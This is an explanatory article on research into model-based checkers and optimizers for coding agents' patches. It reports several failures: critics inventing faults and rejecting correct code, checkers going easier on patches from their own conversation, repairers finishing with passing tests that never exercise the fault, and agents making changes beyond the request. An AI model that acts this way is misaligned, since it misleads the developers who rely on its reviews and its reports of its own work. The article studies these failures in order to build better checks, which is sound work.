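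The team trained a *reward model* to predict these ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic, CriticGPT, to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On errors ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. Training on the inserted bugs seems to have helped, since critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

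A critic that makes more claims finds more bugs, but it also invents more. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off when they used the critic. The system generated 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

score = reward + λ × number of passages criticized

A larger λ favors longer critiques, which catch more errors but also contain more false claims. The team didn't know which setting was best. People who worked with CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer problems, largely because they deleted some of its comments. In a loop without people, the repairer also receives the false claims.

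CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code and couldn't open other files. More recent critics review agents' work on whole repositories and learn from test results instead of human opinion. *SWE-RM* (2025) trains a critic that scores an agent's work without running it, and compares it on SWE-bench Verified with other critics and with methods that run tests.

*Dockerless* (2026) trains a critic to judge patches by imitating a stronger model. The stronger model explores the repository and judges a patch, and hidden tests show whether the verdict was right. The training set keeps only the explorations that reached the right verdict. It also limits the number of failing patches relative to passing ones, which should make it harder for the critic to do well by rejecting everything. The critic receives a reference solution along with the patch, so it is better suited to grading practice tasks than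 to reviewing a fix for a new bug.

*ExecuCritic* (2026) trains the critic together with the model that writes the code. The critic learns to predict whether a program will pass, to rank passing programs above failing ones and to explain failures from a record of the program's run. Its scores influence the code-writing model only where they agree with the results of running the program. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains its critic first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. This critic judges the steps an agent took as well as the result.

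Running tests costs less than paying contractors, and a well-written but false criticism doesn't change the results. A critic that rejects a good patch gets the answer wrong, which should discourage it from inventing problems. However, the critic inherits the faults of the tests. If a patch with an omission passes, the training data labels it correct, and the critic learns to accept similar omissions. In *Dockerless*, an exploration that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason can also enter the training set. Asking the critic to explain failures, as *ExecuCritic* does, might help.

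### Rejecting correct code

A checker that searches for faults may report faults that don't exist. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) gave three models short programming tasks with correct solutions and asked whether the code met the requirements. Because all the solutions were correct, every "no" was a mistake. The table gives the percentage of correct solutions rejected on HumanEval, a set of small Python functions.

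| What the prompt asked for | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict | 47.6 | 40.9 | 22.0 |
| A verdict, then an explanation | 78.0 | 43.3 | 30.5 |
| A verdict, then an explanation and a fix | 89.0 | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| A list of requirements, each marked satisfied or not, then a verdict | 28.0 | 32.3 | 17.1 |
| A summary of the required behavior and of the actual behavior, then a comparison | 14.6 | 26.2 | 22.0 |

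Oddly, asking the model for an explanation makes its verdict worse. Part of the reason may be that the prompts in the second and third rows ask for the verdict before the reasons, and asking for a fix may suggest that something needs fixing. The prompts in the last two rows have the model work through the requirements before it decides, and they don't ask for a fix. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), by the same two researchers, reports that more detailed prompts, particularly those that ask for explanations and corrections, again led to more misjudgments.

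The improved prompts don't help everywhere. On MBPP, another set of small Python tasks, the list of requirements raised GPT-4o's over-rejection from 36.3 to 51.7 percent. The experiment also included no faulty code, so a model that always answered yes would have scored perfectly. The last two prompts may therefore have made the models more careful or merely more lenient. The models tested are old by now. Even so, a team can easily apply the lesson about order by asking for the requirements first and then the verdict, and requesting a correction only after a rejection, in a separate call.

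*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined why models misjudge code. Invented faults were the most common cause of wrong rejections, at 33 percent. The models sometimes criticized statements that weren't in the code, and sometimes reported that a requirement was missing when the code met it. If the checker had to quote the line it objects to, an ordinary program could catch some of the criticisms of nonexistent statements by searching the patch for that line. In 32 percent of wrong acceptances, the model didn't know that the solution had to use some other part of the code. Access to the repository might help with these.

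### Sensitivity to wording and order

The text around a patch can affect the verdict even when the code stays the same. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed models one solution that passed its tests and one that failed, and asked which was better. On 2,409 pairs from code repair, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose correctly 67 percent of the time when the right solution came first and 49 percent when it came second.

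The researchers then added notes about the candidates. When a note said that the first solution's author communicated in a confident, constructive tone, the model mostly chose that solution, so its accuracy rose to 93 percent when the solution was right and fell to 13 percent when it was wrong. The slightly larger Qwen3-4B was steadier, but a note that called the first solution a refined revision still raised its accuracy from 74 to 84 percent when that solution was right and lowered it from 80 to 68 percent when it was wrong.

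A larger GPT model's accuracy also rose, from 83 percent without a note to 93 percent with the "refined" one. Zhao and colleagues tested it only with the right solution first, so the result doesn't show how often the note would have led it to choose a wrong one. A note may also matter less when a checker judges a single patch instead of choosing between two solutions.

After the optimizer shortens an accepted patch, the checker compares the short version with the original. It would be better to give the two versions neutral labels, rather than calling the short one "simplified" or "refined", and to run the check twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two answers differ, the program can keep the original.

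### Reviewing one's own patch

The repairer and the checker often run on the same model, so the checker could judge the repairer's patches too leniently. This bias is hard to test for because, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weaker model's may be right.

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, compensated for this by having different models judge the same pairs of solutions to small Python tasks. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly favored its own solutions, and it stopped doing so when the researchers removed comments and type annotations and replaced the names of local variables with neutral ones. When asked whether a single solution was their own, five models scored between 49 and 58 percent on a measure where guessing gives 50. Claude Haiku apparently favored a style of writing, much of which a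 program can remove before the review. But comments can also tell a reviewer what the code is meant to do, so removing them can take away useful information.

The conversation in which the review takes place seems to matter more. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. The models gave ratings in the same reply as the patch, in a later reply in the same conversation, and in a new conversation where the patch arrived as part of the user's message. The probability that a passing patch got a higher rating than a failing one was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in a later reply and 0.89 in the same reply.

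The lower figures came mainly from higher ratings for incorrect patches, the worst kind of error for a checker. Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference by itself. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that adding the note "generated by your own model family" changed accuracy on code repair by at most about three points. Letting the model reason longer didn't reliably remove the bias either.

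This is the most direct evidence for putting the checker in a fresh conversation. The 0.99 figure is surprisingly high given how many bad patches Google's checker accepted, so the good and bad patches in this experiment were probably easy to tell apart. The effect could be larger or smaller on patches that are harder to judge.

Another test found a smaller advantage for reviewing in a fresh session. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review them. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that the review found. A fresh session scored 28.6 percent and a review in the original session 27.1 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored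 21.7 percent, clearly worse than a fresh one. Song could not verify all of the records and excluded one low-scoring run of reviews in the original session. With that run included, the fresh session's lead over a single review in the original session would have been statistically significant. Because the errors were planted, the experiment is weak evidence about whether a model overlooks its own mistakes.

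Replacing the model doesn't reliably help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song gave the same 30 pieces to other models. GPT-5.4 did not do significantly better than Claude in a fresh session, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Claude. But the models found partly different errors, which is a reason to combine them.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming contest problems. The reviewer worked in a separate call, could not run any code and had to return a final program. GPT-5.5 solved 71.6 percent of the problems alone, 84.5 percent after reviewing its own solutions and 89.7 percent after Claude's review. Claude solved 91.4 percent both alone and after reviewing its own solutions, but 82.8 percent after GPT-5.5's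 review.

A different reviewer helped only when it was the stronger model, which suggests that favoritism was not the main problem. Even then, the result was slightly worse than when Claude wrote the program itself. GPT-5.5's review of Claude's solutions repaired 3 programs and broke 13. The reviewers in this experiment rewrote the code themselves, so every mistaken objection went into the final program before the author could contest it.

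## Giving the checker tests, traces and other evidence it can run

The objection to the Django patch was convincing because anyone could run the query with the 1 in it. Guo and colleagues, whose data includes that patch, measured how much such evidence affects a checker by keeping the reviewing models fixed and changing what the models read.

The researchers' data consists of 411 traces of coding agents working on real issues. Each trace contains a patch and the agent's working record, and the researchers labeled it by running the official tests. Only 213 of the traces, 154 from GPT-5.4 and 59 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, are a mix of correct and defective patches. The other 198 are 61 correct patches and 137 attempts that changed no code. The researchers also assembled 101 controlled cases. In some of these, they deleted one necessary piece from the developers' own patch.

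Six models acted as checkers, ranging from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4.1. All of them are older or smaller than GPT-5.4. In the main comparisons, each model judged each patch five times, and the majority verdict counted.

### Testimony, organized notes and grounded evidence

Guo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence. *Testimony* is whatever the repairer produced, including its summary and the output of tests it ran. *Structured evidence* is notes the review system has organized but not checked, such as a list of requirements with the changed lines that seem to address them, or a warning that something may be missing. *Grounded evidence* comes from a check the review system ran itself, such as a test or a static analysis (a program that looks for errors in code without running it).

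With only the issue and the patch, the checkers accepted almost everything. The Llama model accepted all nine omissions in the 32 Django traces used to develop the method. GPT-4.1 caught 27 percent of the defects. Adding the full trace did not solve the problem. Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, for example, caught only 17 percent of omissions with it.

Organized notes raised both the catch rate and over-rejection. On the same 32 traces, GPT-4.1 caught 91 percent of the defective patches and rejected 86 percent of the acceptable ones. The `isnull` patch shows why. The Llama model voted five to nothing to accept it from the patch alone, but five to nothing to reject it when the notes included a warning that the guard's test could be "surprising for 0/1". Rejecting it was correct, but with notes like these the same model also rejected about three quarters of GPT-5.4's acceptable patches. A correct patch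 to a PHP project drew warnings because it edited a test file and because the agent's test runs had failed, though they failed only because the testing program wasn't installed.

Accurate notes helped the models. In 15 of the controlled cases, the researchers deleted a branch of the code and told the checker exactly what was missing. GPT-4.1's catch rate rose from 0.53 to 1.00 and the Llama model's from 0.07 to 1.00. But a list of possible omissions mixes real ones with imagined ones, and the checker can't tell them apart.

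### What official test results would do

The researchers then gave the checkers the results of the official tests. No deployed system has those results, and the same tests defined the correct answers, so a checker only had to repeat what it was given. This makes the experiment an upper bound. The table covers 122 GPT-5.4 traces outside the development set, of which 90 are defective and 32 are acceptable.

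| Checker | Catch, organized notes | Over-rejection, organized notes | Catch, official results | Over-rejection, official results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 32B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

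The smallest model did far better with test results than GPT-4.1 did without them. A team with a limited budget should probably spend it on better checks before a larger checker, although the six models come from different families, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

Qwen-2.5 72B rejected almost half of the good patches, which is odd because the task was essentially a reading exercise. Guo and colleagues reran the model and examined 198 of its wrong rejections, of which 173 contradicted the evidence they quoted. The model quoted a line showing that the official tests had passed, then gave their failure as its reason for rejecting the patch. The Llama model made much the same mistake on the correct PHP patch in all five votes, apparently because the issue described the old faulty behavior at length.

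When a result is conclusive, an ordinary program should act on it, rather than a model having to read it. A program should also catch empty patches, which it can detect with one line of code. Without test results, the Llama model accepted 64 of the 137 attempts that had changed nothing.

### Tests that have to fail first

In practice, a model usually writes the checker's tests, and such a test can easily pass for a reason unrelated to the fault. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, give the example of a program that formats dates wrongly for some locales. The agent writes a test that the output is a string, which passes after the patch but would also have passed before it.

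Xu and Wu measured how common this is by replaying a repairer's own checks on the original code. The repairer used GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 tasks. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46 percent gave no information about the fault, though some of these showed that the patch hadn't broken something else. In 23.8 percent of ordinary runs, the repairer finished with passing checks, but none of them tested the fault.

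A *fail-on-base test* avoids this problem. The review system runs each generated test on the base (the code before the patch) and keeps the test only if it fails there because the wanted behavior is missing. A failure caused by a missing package or a mistake in the test doesn't count. The system then runs each test it kept on the patched code.

In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a file uploaded to a Django site could end up with permission code 600 (only the owner may read it) or 644 (everyone may read it), depending on how Django handled the upload. The patch made 644 the default. The generated test saved two files and checked that both had code 644. It failed on the unpatched code because one file had code 600, so the system kept the test. The test passed on the patched code, and the patch was correct.

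A test that fails on the base is relevant to the patch, but it can still miss flaws. For the `isnull` task, a test that uses the string `'false'` would fail on the base, where Django raises no error, and pass on the flawed patch. A test that uses the number 1 would fail on both, so only the second test would reveal the omission.

Replaying the tests on the old code took Xu and Wu a median of 11 seconds per run. They also tried telling the repairer when one of its passing tests had passed on the old code too. Compared with a general reminder to consider its evidence, this reduced the share of runs that ended without relevant evidence by 7.8 percentage points. It didn't detectably increase the number of faults fixed, and with a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the replay results brought no improvement over the reminder. Replaying the tests seems more useful for deciding which ones a checker may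 count as evidence than for advising the repairer.

### A cascade of checks

Guo and colleagues built a checker from parts that a team could actually deploy. It tries the cheapest check first and stops as soon as one gives an answer:

1. If the patch changes no code, the system rejects it.
2. If static analysis finds an error that the patch caused, such as a name the patch uses but never defines, the system rejects it. Errors that were already there don't count. Without this rule, the analysis would have rejected two correct patches in the development set.
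3. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the issue and the patch and writes a test, with up to three attempts. If the test doesn't fail properly on the base, the system discards it and goes on to step 4. If the test fails on the base and again on the patched code, the system rejects the patch. If it fails on the base and passes on the patched code, the system accepts the patch.
4. The Llama model reviews whatever is left, with five votes, and may answer "uncertain".

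A model that sees the patch might write a test that merely confirms it. The researchers checked for this and found no tests that passed on the agent's patch but failed on the developers' patch. Tests did worse when the model wrote them without seeing the patch.

They then froze the design and ran it once on 121 held-out GPT-5.4 traces, 89 defective and 32 acceptable. Coverage was 0.89, risk 0.33, catch rate 0.76 and over-rejection rate 0.66. On the 59 Gemini traces, coverage was 0.86, risk 0.26, catch rate 0.80 and over-rejection rate 0.67.

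The published rates for the GPT-5.4 traces are detailed enough to estimate how many cases each stage decided, though rounding could put some of these counts off by one.

| Stage | Rejected: defective / good | Accepted: defective / good | Undecided: defective / good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code change, or an error from static analysis | 15 / 0 | 0 / 0 | |
| Generated test | 9 / 2 | 7 / 3 | |
| Llama model | 44 / 19 | 8 / 1 | 6 / 7 |
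| Total | 68 / 21 | 15 / 4 | 6 / 7 |

The earlier stages left most patches to the Llama model, which had little evidence to judge them by. It rejected 44 of the 58 defective patches it received and 19 of the 27 good ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Nearly all the cascade's false rejections came from this stage.

The generated tests produced a usable result for only about 21 patches. Of the 11 patches rejected because a test failed, 9 (82 percent) were in fact wrong. Of the 10 accepted because a test passed, 3 were correct. These samples are too small to give precise rates, but the direction makes sense. If the test is sound, a failure shows an input that the patched program handles wrongly, whereas a pass shows only that it handles that one input correctly. On another Django task, the patch passed a generated test for one part of the required behavior but failed the official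 tests on a different part. Accepting a patch after one passing test was a rule in Guo and colleagues' fixed design, but they don't recommend it.

Failing tests can also be wrong. In a third Django task, the test required something that wasn't in the issue, and both the developers' own patch and the agent's patch failed it.

### What a rejection is worth

A catch rate of 0.76 sounds respectable. But a developer who receives a rejection wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that the rejected patch is really defective. The answer depends on both error rates and on how many patches were defective to begin with:

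share of rejected patches that are defective = (d × catch) / (d × catch + (1 − d) × over-rejection)

Here *d* is the share of all patches that are defective. On the GPT-5.4 traces, the cascade rejected 0.76 × 89 ≈ 68 defective patches and 0.66 × 32 ≈ 21 good ones. Of the 89 rejected patches, 68 were defective, or 76 percent. Of all 121 patches, 89 were defective, or 74 percent, so a rejection gave the developer almost no information about whether a patch was defective.

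The cascade's acceptances were worse than its rejections. By the counts in the table, 15 of the 19 patches it accepted (79 percent) were defective, a slightly higher share than among those it rejected. Rejecting all 121 patches unread would have been wrong for 32 of them, a risk of 0.26 at full coverage, compared with the cascade's 0.33 at 0.89 coverage. This trivial rule would therefore have beaten the cascade on both measures. Guo and colleagues report that no deployable alternative they tested had at least as much coverage without more risk, which is a fair statement about those alternatives but does not extend to this rule.

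The cascade's rejections are less likely to be correct when the repairer is good. If only 20 percent of the repairer's patches are defective and the cascade's two rates stay the same, then out of 1,000 patches the cascade rejects 152 of the 200 defective ones and 528 of the 800 good ones. Only 22 percent of the 680 rejected patches are defective. The repairer would get 528 correct patches back with objections, and might well break some of them.

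Lowering over-rejection helps more than raising the catch rate. On the same 1,000 patches, a checker that caught every defect but still rejected 66 percent of good patches would be right in 27 percent of its rejections. A checker that still caught 76 percent of defects but rejected only 10 percent of good patches would be right in 66 percent of its rejections.

The 82 percent for failing tests also depends on the mix of patches, because about three quarters of the patches that got a test verdict were defective. If the same tests ran on the team's 1,000 patches, only about a quarter of the patches they rejected would be defective. This projection is very rough because its false-alarm rate comes from only five good patches.

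### Better test writers

The cascade's tests came from a 2025 model. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a much larger scale in *SWEPatchTest*. They collected 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for 619 tasks and used the official tests to label each one correct or incorrect. An agent then wrote a set of tests for each task, and the researchers ran them on the original code, the developers' patch and all the collected agent patches. The researchers had excluded tasks that were easy to write tests for, so the results are probably lower than a team would see on everyday issues.

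| Test writer | Tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' patch | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Every judgment on the task right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected incorrect patches most often but accepted only half of the correct ones. The criterion in the second column is stricter than the fail-on-base rule because it also requires the developers' patch to pass. Most tests that met it still misjudged at least one other patch.

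In one task, for example, the Caddy web server failed to start when a global setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test failed on the old code and passed on the developers' patch. But the test didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted an incorrect patch. It also required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests don't, so it rejected a correct patch. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting, so a checker with only the issue to go by couldn't have known which of these mattered.

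Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1 percent of incorrect patches and accepting 76.5 percent of correct ones. In the stream where 20 percent of patches are defective, a patch that passed these tests would be correct at least 92 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for an untested patch. However, the tests would also reject about a quarter of the correct patches.

Having the checker quote the sentence in the issue that a failing test enforces might reduce false rejections, but this would need testing. If the checker can't find such a sentence, the system could treat the failure as an open question instead of a rejection. This would have helped with the empty setting in Caddy.

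### Recording what the program does

A failing test shows that the result is wrong, but not where the program went wrong. Developers often find out by adding statements that print variable values as the program runs. *From Guessing to Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes *TraceRepair*, which has an agent do this before any other agent writes a patch.

One of the faults it repaired, known as Compress-26, is in a Java library for compressed files. A method has to skip a given number of bytes in a stream. In simplified form, its loop looks like this:

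```java
while (numToSkip > 0) {
    long skipped = input.skip(numToSkip);
    if (skipped == 0) { break; }
    numToSkip -= skipped;
}
```

The test expects 10 and gets 0. An agent that had only the code and this message blamed the subtraction in the last line of the loop and rewrote it, although the program never reaches that line.

*TraceRepair* works as follows:

1. A probe agent reads the faulty method, the failing test and the error message, chooses the variables that seem to matter and inserts logging statements. It doesn't change the method's logic. The system compiles the program and runs the failing test. For Compress-26, the log showed `skipped=0` and then the break, so the loop had stopped on its first pass.
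2. Three repair agents read the log and write patches. The "defensive" one looks for missing checks and fallbacks, the "causal" one traces where the wrong value came from, and the "semantic" one compares the code with its documented behavior. The system builds and tests each patch and returns the first that passes everything.
3. If none passes, the agents criticize one another's patches, using the log and the test results. Each patch is then due for a rewrite by an agent with the same strategy, for up to three rounds.
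4. If there is still no passing patch, a judge agent reads the log and a summary of each remaining proposal and writes a final patch of its own.

For Compress-26, the correct patch reads the remaining bytes when `skip` returns 0, instead of giving up.

With DeepSeek-V3.2, the system produced passing patches for 452 of 673 faults in Defects4J. Two of the researchers inspected these patches and judged 392 correct. The task was easier than on SWE-bench, because the system received a failing test and the exact faulty line. (Knowing only the faulty method cost it little: on one set of faults, correct fixes fell from 177 to 171.)

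The researchers removed the log and the debate separately in tests on 255 faults that each needed changes in a single method. The table gives the number of correct fixes.

| | Without the log | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| Without debate | 102 | 158 |
| With debate | 154 | 177 |

The log and the debate each added more than 50 fixes when used alone. When the other was already in place, the log added 23 and the debate 19, so they evidently fix many of the same faults. The version without debate wrote its patches in a single pass, so some of those 19 fixes may be due to the extra attempts rather than the debate itself. On the full set of faults, 326 of the 392 correct fixes came before any debate, 62 came during its three rounds, and only 4 came from the judge.

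The agents in *TraceRepair* criticize only patches that have failed a test. The process ends as soon as a patch passes, so no agent reviewed the 60 patches that passed but were wrong. The system is therefore good evidence that logs help a repairer, but weaker evidence that they help a checker.

A log can also be a distraction. On 21 newer Java faults, GPT-3.5 fixed 4 without help, 1 when its prompt included an execution trace, 3 when it could use a debugger and 10 as part of *TraceRepair*. The model is old and the counts are small, but the full traces in Guo and colleagues' experiment didn't help much either. A checker would probably do better using a log to answer one specific question. For the `isnull` patch, it could record whether the guard raises an error when the value is 1. This need not take many tokens, since the probe agent used about 5,200 of the 77,000 that *TraceRepair* used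 on an average fault.

### Comparing outputs

Tests are especially weak when the fault is a crash, because there are many bad ways to stop a program from crashing. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agents 213 security faults in C and C++ programs, each with an input that triggers the fault. On average, the agents' patches stopped the failure on that input in 83.1 percent of tasks, but passed a fuller examination in only 45.3 percent. For Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 97.2 and 59.2 percent.

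The fuller examination started with *fuzzing*, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically altered inputs. This produced further inputs that triggered the fault, as well as harmless ones. A correct patch had to safely handle all the inputs that triggered the fault, cause no new memory errors on the harmless ones and pass the project's own tests. The patched program also had to give the same output on the harmless inputs as a version with a reference patch that the researchers had prepared by hand.

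When Shen and colleagues dropped only this last comparison, the agents' apparent success rose by an average of 8.1 percentage points, with a range of 4.7 to 11.3 points across agents. They inspected all 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison, and every one was wrong. In Assimp, a library that loads 3D models, a loop skipped invalid faces without advancing its counter, which led to a write outside the allotted memory. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter. This stopped the overflow, but the library now returned a different number of faces.

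A team reviewing a new patch has no reference patch to compare it with. The researchers suggest comparing the patched program with the unpatched one, though this also flags intended changes. That may be acceptable if the checker looks in the issue for a reason for each difference before judging it. Such a comparison would have immediately exposed the problem with Google's payment-screen patch, which removed the ".00" from amounts throughout the program, if it had included any of the other screens.

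The method's results depend on its inputs. About 7 percent of the Codex patches that passed every check fixed only part of the underlying fault.

### When running code is worth the cost

Running code requires setup for each project, takes time and fills the model's context with output. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps agents repair code. They gave three agents 200 SWE-bench tasks under several rules, from a ban on running the project's code to no limit. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 131 tasks without a limit and 127 under the ban, while Codex with GPT-5.2 solved 148 and 147, respectively. The average difference for these two agents was 1.25 percentage points, well within the range expected from chance. The ban cut Claude Code's token use by more than half and its time by about half, but it cut Codex's token use by only 1 to 13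 percent.

Running code changed some results. Of 600 pairs of attempts across the three agents, 29 succeeded only with unlimited execution and 24 only under the ban. Running code didn't clearly help more on harder tasks. Of the 13 tasks whose official fix had at least four separate changes, Claude Code solved 6 under the ban and 3 without it, but this sample is too small to show whether execution helps or hurts on such tasks.

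The experiment probably understates the value of execution somewhat. Claude Code was told not to run code, and the projects' dependencies were left out, but it still obtained a usable test result in roughly four runs per ten tasks. When Lin and colleagues blocked the commands outright on 100 of the tasks, Claude Code solved 63, compared with 67 when execution was unrestricted. The models may also have memorized some SWE-bench solutions, which would make tests less useful. The researchers also found no difference with an older open model that was less likely to have seen the solutions. But that model solved only 10 percent of the tasks with or without execution and rarely wrote a test that its own patch could pass, so the result is weak evidence about stronger agents.

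The agents' tests explain much of the result. Claude Code's own tests passed at least once on 81 percent of the tasks that it failed under both rules and had tested when allowed. For Codex, the figure was 100 percent. Together with Xu and Wu's finding that nearly half of passing checks give no information about the fault, this suggests that repairers run too many tests whose results can't change what they do next. These findings don't count against a separate checker that runs one well-chosen test.

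Giving a checker tools doesn't guarantee that it will use them well. Guo and colleagues let GPT-4.1 read, search and run code freely on 40 of the GPT-5.4 traces and 20 of the Gemini traces. It ran fewer than one command per patch on average and gave a verdict on only about half of the patches. On the GPT-5.4 traces, 36 percent of its verdicts were wrong, compared with 46 percent for the cascade on the same sample. On the Gemini traces, the figures were 11 and 33 percent, although the 11 percent is one error in nine verdicts. GPT-4.1 read 58 to 84 times as many tokens as the cascade's reviewer, though this comparison leaves out running the cascade's tests.

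It makes sense to start with checks that take little time or compute, such as whether the patch is empty, builds and passes the existing tests near the changed code. Generating a test is worthwhile when it could settle a specific doubt the checker has. Fuzzing is harder to justify for routine patches. Shen and colleagues ran it for 20 minutes per task, which is reasonable for a security fix that an attacker will probe.

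## How an optimizer shortens a patch without breaking it

After the checker accepts a patch, the optimizer looks for changes the task didn't need, which researchers call *over-editing*. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) give an extreme example. They took a short Python function and planted a fault that a one-line change could repair. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 that validated the input, converted data types and resampled a curve. Its patch passed the same five tests as the one-line repair.

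### How much of a patch is unneeded

Agents over-edit a great deal, judging by patch length alone. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared the passing patches of 28 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with the developers' patches for the same tasks. The median system added and deleted 121.78 percent more lines than the developers. Its patches also touched 13 percent more files and added more branches to the code.

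Some of this extra length is harmless. SWE-bench stores the developers' tests separately from their fix, so the comparison counts tests written by agents but not those written by developers. In Luo and colleagues' data, the four systems with the most extra length also left tests or scratch scripts in their patches most often. In other cases, every line of a long patch may be necessary.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested whether each change in a patch was needed. They used 6,728 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests, written by 18 models working through GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. The researchers split each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the hidden tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

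On average, 11 percent of the program-code blocks in a patch were unneeded, but more than half of the patches had only one program-code block, which counts as needed by definition. Across all patches combined, about 26 percent of these blocks were unneeded.

Developers' patches had a slightly higher share of unneeded code on the same test, 14 percent on average and 33 percent when pooled. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, and only three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left significantly more. The median model still changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers overall, but only 0.86 times as many lines of program code. Of the edits that the hidden tests didn't require, 61 percent were to test files, 21 percent to program code and 13 percent to documentation.

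A block may do something useful even if the patch passes the tests without it. To find out, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that called the changed code. They ran each script on the full patch, on the patch without the block and on the developers' version. The table covers 3,559 blocks that weren't needed to pass the tests.

| Effect of the block | Share of blocks |
|---|---|
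| Changes behavior, and the developers' version behaves like the full patch | 35.5% |
| Changes behavior, and the developers' version behaves like the patch without the block | 44.6% |
| Changes behavior, with no clear match | 8.4% |
| No change found | 11.5% |

The top row should worry anyone who builds an optimizer, because more than a third of the supposedly unneeded blocks did something that the developers' fix also did but the tests didn't check. Only about one block in nine could be removed without any visible effect.

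If the blocks in the top row count as needed, the comparison with developers reverses, with 7.5 percent of an average agent's patch unneeded against 3.0 percent of a developer's. But this standard favors developers because it compares behavior with the developer's patch, which always matches itself. If every change in behavior counts as needed, agents again have slightly less unneeded code than developers, at 2.2 percent. Whether agents over-edit more than people on these tasks seems to depend mostly on which changes count as needed.

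Patches for longer tasks contain more code that can be removed. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 larger tasks in five programming languages, about 20 percent of the code blocks in an average patch were unneeded, roughly the same share as in developers' patches. Models that solved more of these tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code, so over-editing may not disappear as models improve.

### Where the extra code comes from

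One explanation for overly long patches is that agents don't remove edits that turn out to be unnecessary. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) describes how SWE-agent fixed a memory leak in the Linux kernel. The agent edited the code and ran the test repeatedly until the test passed in the third round. By then it had changed 21 lines, but the fix needed only three. The rest were left over from failed attempts or were extra changes made in the last round.

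Goel and colleagues, however, traced every code block to the last step in the agent's working record that had changed it. The agent wrote only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks, or 4 percent, while exploring, reproducing the fault or testing an idea. It produced 83 percent while writing the fix itself and 11 percent while revising it. When the researchers cut off runs at the point where the agent's own tests first passed, the number of code blocks fell by only 2 percent.

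The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. If an agent leaves a failed attempt in the patch and presents it as part of the solution, Mathai and colleagues would call it a leftover, while Goel and colleagues would probably attribute it to a fix step. The 18 models in the later study also seldom revised their fixes, whereas fixing a kernel fault can take several rounds. Still, an optimizer has to examine the fix itself, because deleting only debugging messages and abandoned scripts would miss nearly all the unneeded code in Goel and colleagues' patches.

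Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked two models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, why some passing patches were longer than the developers'. They left out tests and newly added files, and the models could give several causes for one patch. The models found verbose code in about 60 percent of these patches, *scope creep* (changes beyond the request) in 50 to 65 percent, needless defensive checks in 20 to 30 percent, and excessive documentation in a similar share. These figures are probably too high, because the prompt described the developers' patch as the minimal, optimal solution and required at least one criticism of every longer patch.

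The categories are still useful because they call for different remedies. An optimizer can delete an unrelated change or a needless check, but it has to rewrite verbose code to shorten it. For example, if a patch uses a ten-line loop where one call to an existing function would do, removing any line of the loop breaks the fix, so Goel and colleagues' method would count the whole loop as needed.

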